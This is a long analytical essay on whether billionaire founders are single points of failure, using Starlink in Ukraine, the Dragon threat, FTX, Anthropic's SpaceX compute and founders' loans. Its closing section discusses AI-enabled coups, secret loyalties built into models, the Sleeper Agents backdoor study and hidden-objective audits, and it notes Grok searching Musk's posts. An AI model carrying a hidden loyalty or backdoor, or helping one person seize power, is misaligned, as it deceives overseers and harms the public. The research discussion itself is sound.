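The formula gives a rough idea of how uneven American billionaires' wealth is. According to an analysis by the campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness, cited by Common Dreams, 977 billionaires hold $9.24 trillion, and 16 of them hold $4 trillion of that. If Musk has $1 trillion and each fortune varies independently by 30 percent a year, the total would vary by at least 4 percent a year, compared with 1 percent if all 977 fortunes were equal.

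But fortunes tend to rise and fall together, and this can matter as much as their size. If the 100 equal donors' fortunes had a correlation of 0.25, the total would vary by about 15 percent, the same as in the example where one independent donor had half of everything. A law that divided one AI fortune into 100 equal parts would therefore do much less to steady the total if all the new owners kept their stock in the same company.

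A small supplier can also cause widespread damage if everyone relies on it. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues show in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* that shocks to single industries cause large swings in the whole economy only if some industries are far more important suppliers than others, including to other suppliers. Rich lists do not measure how important a founder's company is as a supplier.

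### How a person can fail

Bad judgment is probably the most common way for a person to fail, and it may not look like failure at first. A founder who is healthy, sincere and in charge can give a mistaken order, and staff will carry it out efficiently. Those whose jobs depend on the founder have little reason to object. An independent body therefore needs to be able to stop the order before it does damage.

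A founder's incapacity may be harder to prepare for than their death, which can be covered by a will, a trust or a named successor. A founder in a coma or with early dementia still legally owns their votes. Unless they have already authorised somebody else to cast those votes, it may be impossible to use them until a court appoints a guardian. Relatives and colleagues may also hide the illness for months.

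A state can coerce a founder by threatening to arrest them, withdraw a contract or close a factory, and the founder's decisions may still look voluntary from outside. A government would have to intimidate one man to direct Musk's votes at SpaceX, but four founders to direct the controlling share at Anthropic. The 5 percent in the earlier examples is also misleading here, because machine parts fail at random, while coercers choose their targets and have more reason to pressure a person when more depends on them.

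Hostile intent is presumably much rarer, but substitutes offer less protection against it because a founder who wants to do harm can dismiss possible successors or lock them out of the company's systems. The best protection is to ensure that nobody can take the most dangerous actions alone.

A founder can also lose the fortune. Tesla lost more than $800 billion of market value in early 2025 before it recovered, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). The commentary describes this exposure as somewhat reassuring, since Musk can keep his wealth only if projects such as the Starship rocket and self-driving cars succeed. The risk of such losses does discipline founders, but the losses also hurt anyone who relied on their money. A charity that hired staff because a donor pledged shares may have to dismiss them if the shares fall, even if the donor did nothing wrong.

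### What concentration does not prove

Critics can accept these calculations and still deny that large fortunes threaten society. Concentration means one person could have a large effect, but not necessarily a catastrophic one. SpaceX kept operating when Musk's fortune shrank in the summer of 2026. Other companies can replace a failed supplier, courts can suspend an order, and governments can take over an essential service. Unlike a spacecraft, a society also has many people who will improvise when a plan fails.

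A full argument has to explain why these defences would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a similar standard for claims about catastrophic AI risk. It calls for separate evidence that something goes wrong, that the damage spreads, that the barriers against it fail and that recovery is impossible.

As an invented example, suppose a founder has a 5 percent chance of failure in a year. The damage then has a 30 percent chance of spreading beyond the founder's own companies, the barriers have a 20 percent chance of failing if it spreads, and recovery has a 10 percent chance of failing after that. Multiplying these gives a 0.03 percent chance of catastrophe a year, or about one in 3,300, even though the first failure is fairly likely. If the last three chances were each 80 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 2.6 percent a year.

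The dispute is largely about how likely courts, competitors and governments are to fail as checks on a founder. Critics expect the chances to be low because these institutions are separate from the founder. Supporters of limits on wealth can reply that the founder's money may already have weakened them, for example by helping to elect the officials who would have to intervene. If so, these checks are most likely to fail when society needs them.

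The damage may also build up slowly. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could lose control of their institutions through gradual delegation, without any sudden disaster. An agency that relies on a founder's company for ten years may lose the staff who know how to do the work, so it can no longer use the substitute it planned at the start. Ten years without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the agency could cope without the founder. A drill in which its own staff ran the service for a week would be better evidence.

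Supporters also need to compare this risk with the risks of the alternatives. Moving a founder's power to a state could make one official the single point of failure instead, and dividing it among many people could make it more likely that one of them acts alone and causes harm.

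## Cases in which institutions depended on one rich person

The claim that founders are a single point of failure is easiest to check where an institution relied on one of them and something went wrong. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the closest case to a real test, because people familiar with the order say Musk once cut the service during a battle.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink, and Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals, about half of them from Poland. Troops use them to talk to commanders, watch drone video and aim artillery.

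In late September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory around Kherson, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage there and in some other areas Russia had seized, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (2025). Staff switched off at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official said troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result.

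The three people believed Musk feared that Ukraine's advance would provoke a nuclear attack. Some senior US officials had the same fear, so Musk may have given the order in good faith. But Ukrainian officials learned of the outage only when it happened, and the Pentagon contacts they called in a panic could explain very little.

Musk wrote in March 2025 that "we would never do such a thing", and SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate without identifying any error. The evidence for the order itself comes from anonymous sources, though two named people who were in southern Ukraine at the time described losing the connection. People often confuse this episode with one in Crimea the same month, when Musk says he refused a request to turn coverage on.

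Of the two witnesses, a military signals specialist said the outage lasted several hours, while a drone expert said it lasted several days. Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to, so its troops had to wait for SpaceX. The order disrupted an operation, but the troops eventually recaptured Beryslav and Kherson.

Musk's wealth explains little of this. He gave the order as head of a company with no real rival, and a chief executive who owned no shares could have done the same. His voting control meant that other shareholders couldn't dismiss him afterwards, but even an independent board would probably have met too late to help the troops at Beryslav.

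On 24 July 2025, a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for several hours. A Ukrainian commander reported that it was down across the entire front for about two and a half hours. The army lost its connection as it had in 2022, but this time the loss did not result from a founder's decision, and breaking up Musk's fortune would not have prevented it.

### The speed limits of October 2026

In early 2026 SpaceX began disconnecting Starlink terminals that moved above a set speed. The stated aim was to help Ukraine, because Russian units had been mounting terminals on attack drones. Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, the military-grade version of the service, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026).

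On the night of 13 October, Starshield terminals began losing connection too. Meduza reports that drones lost connection above 160 km/h at first and above 60 to 80 km/h the next day, before the limit rose again. Troops had to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. The limits also slowed the interceptor drones that shoot down Russian attack drones. On 24 October, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) recorded stable connections above 400 km/h, so full recovery took about ten days.

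Nobody has established who ordered the limits on Ukraine's use of Starshield. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) cites two US officials and a Western official who said the order came from inside the White House. Trump was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries, because he blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the midterms. Musk said any limit is up to the military or the president because the US government owns and controls Starshield. But CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cites other sources who said the decision was Musk's own.

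Officials' public statements did not settle who decided to slow Starlink service in Ukraine. Trump said he hadn't made the decision and that Musk was not to blame, while Vice President Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk (Blann and Morton, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, 2026). The secretaries of state and defence denied the administration was involved. The Pentagon's inspector general then turned down a request from lawmakers from both parties to investigate (Associated Press, *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine*, 2026).

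Who gave the order affects whether this case supports the claim. If the White House did, the government was responsible for the failure, and a smaller fortune for Musk would not have prevented it. If Musk did, he had interrupted an army's communications for a second time, on a system he describes as government property. If either can slow the service alone, Ukraine needs both to remain friendly, which is riskier than depending on one.

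*Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk’s SpaceX without answers* (Cohen, Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, who becomes chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January, has warned that it cannot authorise money for "systems that the government will not fully control". By the time of that warning, Zelensky was reporting new limits.

Ukraine's alternatives to Starlink are improving slowly. The largest, the European network OneWeb, has more than 600 satellites, compared with about 9,600 for Starlink. OneWeb's terminals cost up to $10,000, and even the portable military version weighs about nine kilograms (Averre, 2026, *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*). The European Union's own network, IRIS², will not launch its first satellites until 2029. Two Finnish companies, ICEYE and Nokia, agreed in October to explore a network for Ukraine and expect the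 first satellites of their wider programme in 2028.

Some of these substitutes also rely on SpaceX. A SpaceX rocket launched the first satellite for Ukraine's own network on 1 October, and OneWeb has booked SpaceX to launch 32 replacement satellites. The satellites don't need SpaceX once they are in orbit, so the main risk is delay. But a founder who wanted to keep Ukraine dependent could refuse to launch them, and Europe's own rockets fly much less often.

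Other governments have guarded against this dependence in different ways. Poland pays for several military and commercial systems at once, and its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argues that a country at war needs duplicates even if they cost more. Taiwan is building its own satellites as a backup in case of war, and its officials have expressed concern about Musk's business interests in China, where Tesla has a major factory.

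### The threat to withdraw Dragon

On 5 June 2025, during their public quarrel, Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied on X that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. A few hours later, after another user advised him to cool off, he wrote that SpaceX would not decommission it.

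The threat delayed no flights, but NASA's lawyers felt they had to consider whether a social media post counted as notice to end a contract, according to Reuters. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of the agency, said the government needed contractual assurances that Musk would not cut off services.

NASA had no good substitute for SpaceX's Dragon capsule. Boeing's Starliner had carried astronauts only once, in June 2024, and had so many problems that its crew came home nine months later in a Dragon. NASA later decided that Starliner's next flight would carry only cargo. Russia's Soyuz capsule could take some Americans, as it did for the nine years between the last space shuttle flight in 2011 and Dragon's first flight with a crew. But Russia would have decided how many seats to offer, and an accident in November 2025 damaged the pad it uses for crew launches.

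The US government also relies on SpaceX for cargo and military launches. SpaceX says that in 2025 it launched all five US crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station and 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions. One of the five station missions carried a Cygnus cargo ship belonging to Northrop Grumman, a competitor.

The government might have been able to overrule Musk. SpaceX had signed contracts, and the Defense Production Act lets a president order companies to prioritize national defence work. Nobody tested these powers, because the threat lasted only hours. The government also had financial leverage through about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX. But The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that officials had reviewed those contracts after the quarrel and concluded that they could not cancel most of them without harming the Pentagon and NASA.

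Musk's threat was serious because of SpaceX's dominance, and it was believable because his voting control meant no director or shareholder could have stopped him from carrying it out. His wealth mattered more at the start, when he put about $100 million of his own money into SpaceX. Defenders of founders can fairly say that without him NASA might still be buying seats from Russia. NASA had also paid Boeing more than it paid SpaceX to develop a crew capsule so that it would have two suppliers, but it became dependent on SpaceX because Boeing failed as the second supplier.

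### The collapse of FTX

Private wealth was the main cause of dependence in the case of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He planned to give away most of his fortune, largely to reduce risks from AI and pandemics. In early November 2022 Bloomberg valued the fortune at about $16 billion. Customers then rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them because it had lent billions of dollars of their deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Within a week the fortune was practically gone, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

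His main fund for these causes, the FTX Future Fund, had opened in February 2022. It said it would give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million. The whole staff resigned on 10 November and said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

Other recipients lost promised money. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, had received about $1.6 million of a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation. The Intercept had received $500,000 of a $4 million grant, and its editor said the loss left a significant hole in its budget.

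Groups that had already received money from FTX were also at risk, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover payments that a company made shortly before it failed. A charity that had spent the money could therefore owe more than it had left. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in the effective altruism movement, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe, said it would return its $1.25 million grant. FTX's estate also demanded records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million.

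The obvious substitute was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, but paused most new commitments in the same field while it decided how much stricter to be. Its resources had also shrunk, because much of Moskovitz's wealth was in Meta, whose shares fell by about 64 percent in 2022 and hit their lowest point days before FTX failed. The two donors weakened at the same time partly because both fortunes had depended on investors' enthusiasm for technology.

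AI safety research as a whole survived. Larger groups had reserves or other donors, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped with emergency grants. Smaller projects had less backup funding, and a replacement grant that took six months came too late for people who had left jobs because they were promised a grant. It is unclear how many of them gave up.

FTX's customers waited much longer. The bankruptcy estate made its first repayments to them in February 2025, more than two years after the collapse. Most customers got back more than their accounts had been worth in November 2022, but they missed most of the later rise in cryptocurrency prices.

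Nobody inside FTX could overrule Bankman-Fried. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy and had earlier managed what remained of Enron, told the court he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. Better controls might have stopped the fraud, but the grantees would have been almost as exposed to an ordinary crash in cryptocurrency prices, which had already ruined several of FTX's competitors that year.

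### SpaceX's reliance on Musk

SpaceX told investors that it is "highly dependent" on Musk's leadership and that his other companies could compete with it (Hawkins, 2026, *In SpaceX's IPO, Elon Musk is a risk factor*). This is weaker evidence than it seems that he is a single point of failure, because companies list every risk they can think of in case shareholders sue over one they left out. Tesla has used nearly the same words about Musk in its annual reports for years.

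Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, has run its daily operations since 2008. The company's riskier plans, such as data centres in orbit and a city on Mars, depend much more on Musk, because few other executives would spend so much on them. Dropping these plans would hurt shareholders but would hardly affect NASA or Ukraine. Musk's death might make SpaceX a steadier supplier, depending on who inherited his voting shares.

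*SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (Phillips, 2026) quotes SpaceX's warning that Musk's statements and his other ventures could affect its relations with customers and regulators. This has already happened in Brazil. In August 2024 a judge on the country's Supreme Court froze Starlink's bank accounts there to collect fines from X. Starlink was drawn into the social media company's dispute because Musk controlled both, although they were then separate companies. *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (Washington Technology, 2026) mentions Brazil among the entanglements that could threaten SpaceX's government business.

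### Anthropic's computing contract

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The chips are at Colossus and Colossus II, the data centres that xAI built to train Grok. Anthropic therefore depends for part of its computing power on a company controlled by Elon Musk, the owner of its rival xAI.

The contract's length gives Anthropic less protection than it appears to, because after the first three months either side can end it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX says in the same filing that building a 100-megawatt data centre from scratch normally takes about two years. It says it brought its own two sites online in 122 and 91 days, the first of them inside an existing factory, but Anthropic could hardly count on matching that. If Musk ended the contract, Anthropic would probably lose the chips long before it could build replacement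 capacity.

If Anthropic suddenly lost the SpaceX chips, it would still have large amounts of computing power from Amazon and Google. In October 2025 Google agreed to provide up to a million of its own AI chips. The loss would probably slow research and tighten limits on customers, a serious setback but well short of closure. Google also competes with Anthropic, so relying on a rival is fairly normal in this industry. Unlike at SpaceX, however, no one person at Google has a majority of the votes.

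Ending the contract would hurt SpaceX too. The company had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and the contract is worth about 80 percent of that. This gives Musk a strong financial reason to keep it. But the Dragon threat would also have cost SpaceX billions, and he still made it, though he withdrew it within a few hours. He might also have a commercial reason to take the chips back, because SpaceX tells investors it can reassign the capacity to its own AI work if needed.

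Much of the problem comes from voting control, because SpaceX's other shareholders could not block a decision made to spite a competitor, even if it hurt them. The rest comes from the shortage of advanced chips. If Anthropic could rent 325,000 chips elsewhere within 90 days, it would matter much less who controlled the chips it rents now.

### California's income tax

California relies on taxes from rich people more than most states do. Its income tax provides about two-thirds of the general fund, which pays for schools, health care and prisons. The top 1 percent of earners paid about half of that tax in 2021 and about 40 percent in 2022. Much of their income comes from shares, either as pay or as profits from selling them, so the state's revenue rises and falls with the stock market.

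California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on the budget, reported that income tax collections dropped by 25 percent in the 2022–23 budget year, after technology shares fell in 2022. The decline was similar to those of the dot-com crash and the Great Recession. The office also estimated in 2024 that stock pay at four large technology companies accounted for about a tenth of all income tax that employers withheld from wages.

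The state was slow to notice the drop because the federal government and California had postponed the 2023 filing deadline from April to the autumn after winter storms. Legislators therefore passed a budget in June without knowing how much rich residents owed. Revenue for 2022–23 was $26 billion lower than they had assumed, and in December 2023 the analyst estimated a deficit of $68 billion.

California covered the gap with spending cuts, delays, borrowing between funds and withdrawals from its reserves. Services suffered, but the state kept paying its bills. Income tax collections partly recovered the next year and grew strongly in 2025 as investors bought AI shares. In November 2025 the analyst warned that the market might be overheated, which would leave the state exposed to another fall.

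No single resident accounts for much of these totals. In Anthropic's November offering, the seven founders sold shares worth about $2 billion in total. If they all live in California and pay the top rate of 13.3 percent on the whole amount, the state would receive about $260 million, or roughly 0.2 percent of its annual income tax revenue. Anthropic's employees matter more as a group. If they and the founders sold a tenth of their $433 billion in shares in one year, the tax could be nearly $6 billion.

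California's budget is volatile because a common cause can reduce the incomes of many thousands of households at once, but it does not have a single point of failure. A smaller state can come closer to having one. In 2016 New Jersey's legislative budget officer warned that a single taxpayer's move could upset the state's revenue forecast. Reporters identified the taxpayer as David Tepper, a hedge fund manager who had moved to Florida. A 1 percent error in the income tax forecast was worth about $140 million, but the state had other taxpayers and could adjust its budget.

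### Loans secured on founders' shares

Founders often borrow against their shares instead of selling them, which gives them cash without triggering tax on the gain or giving up voting rights. Lenders usually lend only a small part of the shares' value. If the price falls too far, they can demand more security, known as a margin call, or sell the shares.

Suppose a founder pledges shares worth $100 billion and borrows $20 billion, and the lender can make a margin call when the debt exceeds 35 percent of the shares' value. The debt reaches that level if the share price falls by about 43 percent, which leaves the shares worth $57 billion. To bring the debt back to 20 percent, the founder must pledge another $43 billion of shares or sell about $10.7 billion of the pledged ones and put the money toward the loan. If the sale pushes the price down further, the founder has to sell more.

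In October 2008, Aubrey McClendon, who co-founded the gas producer Chesapeake Energy, had to sell about 94 percent of his shares in the company within three days. He had borrowed to buy more shares, and their price had collapsed. Chesapeake kept producing gas throughout, and he remained chief executive until 2013.

The company can also suffer if its directors try to prevent such a sale. Bernie Ebbers, the chief executive of the telephone company WorldCom, had borrowed heavily against his shares, and between 2000 and 2002 the board lent him about $400 million so he would not have to sell them. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after a huge accounting fraud. The loans did not cause the bankruptcy, but they show how a founder's or executive's private debts can put other shareholders' money at risk.

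Among today's founders, Larry Ellison has probably pledged the most stock as collateral. In 2025 Oracle reported that 346 million of his shares, about 30 percent of his holding, secured personal debts. Oracle doesn't say how much he owes, so outsiders cannot work out how far the share price would have to fall to force him to sell. Paramount has also relied on his wealth. In December 2025 he personally guaranteed $40.4 billion for its bid for Warner Bros. Discovery.

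Musk has pledged very few SpaceX shares as collateral, but in 2024 Tesla reported that he had pledged about 238 million of its shares. Tesla limits his borrowing to $3.5 billion or a quarter of the pledged shares' value, whichever is lower. Tesla shares traded at about $170 that spring, and the price would have had to fall by about 65 percent before a debt of $3.5 billion reached the one-quarter limit. Rules like this make a forced sale much less likely.

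Very large borrowing by one rich person can damage banks. Archegos, which managed the private fortune of the investor Bill Hwang, used borrowed money to build up huge positions in a few companies' shares and collapsed in March 2021. Its banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. Each bank could see only its own dealings with Hwang, so none knew how much he owed altogether. The banking system absorbed the losses, but they weakened Credit Suisse, whose rescue the Swiss government arranged two years later.

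### The cases against the three conditions

If the reported account is right, the 2022 Starlink order is the only case here that clearly meets all three conditions for a single point of failure in an institution as large as an army. FTX met those conditions for some of the groups it funded.

| Case | Did a vital function depend on one person? | Was there no substitute in time? | Could nobody overrule them? | Single point of failure? |
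|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink order, 2022 | Yes, for front-line communications | Yes | Yes, while the outage lasted | Yes, if the reports are right |
| Starlink software fault, July 2025 | No, it depended on the company | Yes | Nobody had given an order | The company, but not Musk |
| Starshield speed limits, October 2026 | Disputed | Yes | Ukraine could not; Washington perhaps could | Unclear until someone establishes who gave the order |
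| Dragon threat, June 2025 | Yes, for US crew transport | Yes | Untested | Possibly, but Musk withdrew the threat |
| FTX's grants, 2022 | Yes, for groups with no other large donor | Yes for some, no for most large groups | Yes | For some groups, but not for AI safety research as a whole |
| SpaceX's daily operations | No, other managers run them | No | Yes, inside the company | No |
| Anthropic's rented chips | Partly, because it has other suppliers | Partly | Yes, inside SpaceX | No, though losing them would hurt |
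| California's budget | No, it depends on many thousands of taxpayers | No, it has reserves and can cut spending | No, the legislature can change the budget | No |
| Founders' share-backed loans | Rarely | No, in the cases above | No, lenders can force a sale | No |

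## What advanced AI would add

In the cases so far, the rich person needed other people's cooperation. SpaceX engineers had to switch off the Starlink terminals in 2022, and Sam Altman got his job back at OpenAI because its staff would not work for anyone else. Advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the work people are now paid to do, could shift power towards owners in three ways. Ordinary citizens could lose the leverage they get from being able to withhold their work. Existing fortunes could grow so fast that nobody living on wages could catch up. And owners could give machines orders that employees would refuse.

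Power is still spread fairly widely. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society, notes in *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that no country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent.

### Lost leverage

People who do necessary work can stop doing it. In April 1893, Belgian workers went on a general strike to demand the vote. Within a week, parliament gave it to nearly all men over 25, though richer and better-educated men got extra votes. Governments also depend on workers for tax revenue. In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax supplied about 11 percent.

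Amodei argued in January 2026 that democracy ultimately rests on this need for the population's work. If the economy can run without most people's work, they lose their economic leverage, and a small group could effectively control government policy through its wealth. Amodei treats this as a separate problem from unemployment. A country could pay every citizen a generous income and still have this problem, because people who live on payments from the state have no work to withhold if the payments stop.

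The argument holds only if AI replaces nearly all work, because replacing part of it has usually helped workers. When machines did 90 percent of a farm job, a farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent and earn more. When machines later took over almost all farm work, people moved to factories and offices. Amodei expects AI to break this pattern because it covers a wide range of mental abilities, including those that new jobs would need. Developers also often find and fix a model's weaknesses within months, which leaves fewer gaps for people to fill.

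Comparative advantage may not protect workers from advanced AI, though economists often argue that it will. A lawyer who types faster than their secretary still employs the secretary because the lawyer has limited time. But a company that can run another copy of an AI lawyer for a few cents has no such limit until it runs short of chips or electricity. Amodei adds that if AI is thousands of times as productive as a person, even small costs of dealing with people could make them not worth hiring, and those who still found work could earn very little.

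In his essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024), Rudolf Laine points out that money is a surprisingly poor way to get results today. A billionaire who wants a great research team has to find talented people, judge their ability and persuade them to care about the project. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, the same money would buy more copies of an excellent researcher. Talented people without money would lose their best way of becoming powerful. Anthropic's founders could leave OpenAI in 2021 and build a rival because investors needed their skills. If nobody needs such skills, today's rich will face fewer challengers, and fewer people will be able to replace them if they fail.

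About a week later, Beren Millidge disagreed in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Owners who leave every decision to AI systems that understand the business better than they do may lose real control even if they keep legal title. Millidge compares them to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned much of the wealth when industry began to grow but still lost most of their power.

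*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from the economy to states and culture. Institutions have served people's interests partly because of explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they could not function without people. In the paper's scenario, companies replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, then use the profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Anyone who resists these changes loses out to competitors. The paper argues that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible without anyone having planned it.

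This does not fit the claim about founders very well, because society's failure would not start with one person. A founder who chose on principle to keep human staff would be among those who lost out, so even the owners might not be in control.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Hadshar described a version in which a few people do have control. She imagined a United States where elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe. This would be harder to notice than a coup, and citizens might not object until they wanted something the oligarchs opposed.

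The closest evidence on what happens when workers lose leverage comes from oil states, whose governments can live on oil money instead of taxing workers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Laine and Drago, 2025) makes this comparison. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries exporting a lot of oil tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not generally make a country less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. This suggests that countries have a better chance of keeping strong institutions if they built them before the oil money arrived.

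Pensioners are another reason for doubt, because most of them do no paid work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. About three in four American citizens over 65 voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. Votes can evidently protect people who have no labour to withhold. However, today's pensioners live in a society that still needs their children's work, and nobody has seen what happens to elections in a society that needs almost no human labour.

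### Compounding

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow when the return on wealth exceeds the economy's growth rate, unless wars or taxes interrupt the process. Many economists replied that the return falls as capital accumulates. For example, a farm with one driver gains little from a second tractor. Matthew Rognlie added in 2015 that most of the long-run rise in capital's share of income since the Second World War came from housing, which has little to do with machines replacing workers.

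In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel ask whether Piketty's claim that accumulating capital raises its owners' share of income was wrong about the past but will be right about the future. Because a self-driving tractor needs no driver, a second one can add as much output as the first, until the farm runs out of land. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital can replace labour in this way. When it is below 1, as most estimates for the past are, accumulating capital lowers its owners' share of income and raises workers' share. When it is above 1, the owners' share rises instead and can approach the whole of national income.

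Suppose all households together own $100 trillion, a founder owns $1 trillion of it, and wealth earns 6 percent a year. The founder reinvests everything. Everyone else earns $5.94 trillion from their wealth and $15 trillion in wages. They spend $15 trillion and save the other $5.94 trillion, so their wealth also grows by 6 percent and the founder's share stays at 1 percent.

Suppose AI does all the work and the $15 trillion in wages goes to the owners of capital instead. Total income is still $21 trillion, so wealth earns 21 percent, and the founder's fortune grows at that rate. Everyone else receives $20.79 trillion and still spends $15 trillion, so their wealth grows by about 5.8 percent. The table shows the founder's share of all wealth if these growth rates last.

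| Years | Founder's share if people earn wages | Founder's share if AI does all the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1% | 12.8% |
| 30 | 1% | 35.9% |

The founder's share grows because the founder reinvests more of the return than everyone else does. If the founder spent, gave away or paid in tax 72 percent of the return, the same fraction that everyone else spends, the founder's share would stay at 1 percent however high the return was. People who own very little would receive much less than the average. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5 percent of household wealth. If the poorer half in the example owned the same share, and the example had as many households as the United States, each of those poorer households would receive about $8,000 a year unless the government gave them more.

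Fortunes have usually broken up eventually, because heirs spend them, businesses fail and governments change. Trammell and Patel worry that AI could make all three rarer. The world could become more stable, and AI trustees could follow a dead founder's instructions indefinitely. In the earlier random-growth example, these changes would lower the exit rate and so produce larger top fortunes, as letting billionaires live much longer would. Trammell and Patel also point out that fast-growing companies increasingly stay private, so ordinary savers cannot buy in until much of the growth is over.

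Critics dispute nearly every step of the argument. Returns of 21 percent would attract investment until something else, such as land, energy or chips, became scarce, and the gains would then go to its owners. Share prices also include the profits investors expect from AI. If those expectations are right, Musk's shares will earn an ordinary return from now on, because he has already received much of the gain. And a founder whose wealth is in one company can lose most of it to a better competitor, unlike an investor who owns shares in every company.

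Others dispute the essay's picture of the future economy. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied in January 2026 that people will keep paying for things because other people made them, so wages would not disappear. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the essay assumes too much of the present will continue, including property rights and human control over AI. If either breaks down, shares may be worth very little.

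These objections weaken the thirty-year projection more than the first step. If AI moves a large part of national income from wages to capital, people who already own a lot of capital gain at once, before any compounding. Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and the businesses built on them earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion, with personal fortunes "well into the trillions". Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote this and passed $1 trillion five months later, while AI was still far from taking over most work.

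### Workers who do not refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them may refuse. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the order down about two and a half hours after he announced it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could remove a leader's need for other people's cooperation. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. The danger is greatest in the armed forces, where robots and drones could follow one person's orders. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective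 if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Even the people who helped with the coup could soon be out of work, and the new ruler would no longer have to keep them happy.

A second route is a secret loyalty, in which an AI system seems to serve the public while it advances a hidden agenda. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with AI that obeys his or her orders. That AI could build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors, and no other person would need to know. The company sells the models to the army, and they pass the security tests. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects a greater danger here than foreign spies or government officials, because they control how the models learn.

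Experiments show that parts of this are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But when Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective in 2025 and asked four teams to find it, three succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but not inspect its weights or training data, failed. A customer with only that level of access, such as an army, may therefore be unable to detect a hidden loyalty. A loyalty can also arise by accident, which seems to have happened when Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering questions.

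The remaining route is exclusive access. According to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), the leading AI companies are now within months of one another, so customers can switch between them fairly easily. A short lead would matter far more if AI greatly accelerated AI research. If research ran ten times as fast, a company three months ahead would have a lead equal to two and a half years at the old pace. Its rivals' models might then be useless against its own. Police and armies would have to rely on that company's AI for protection, even from the company itself. The company could also keep its best model for its own use and develop weapons with it.

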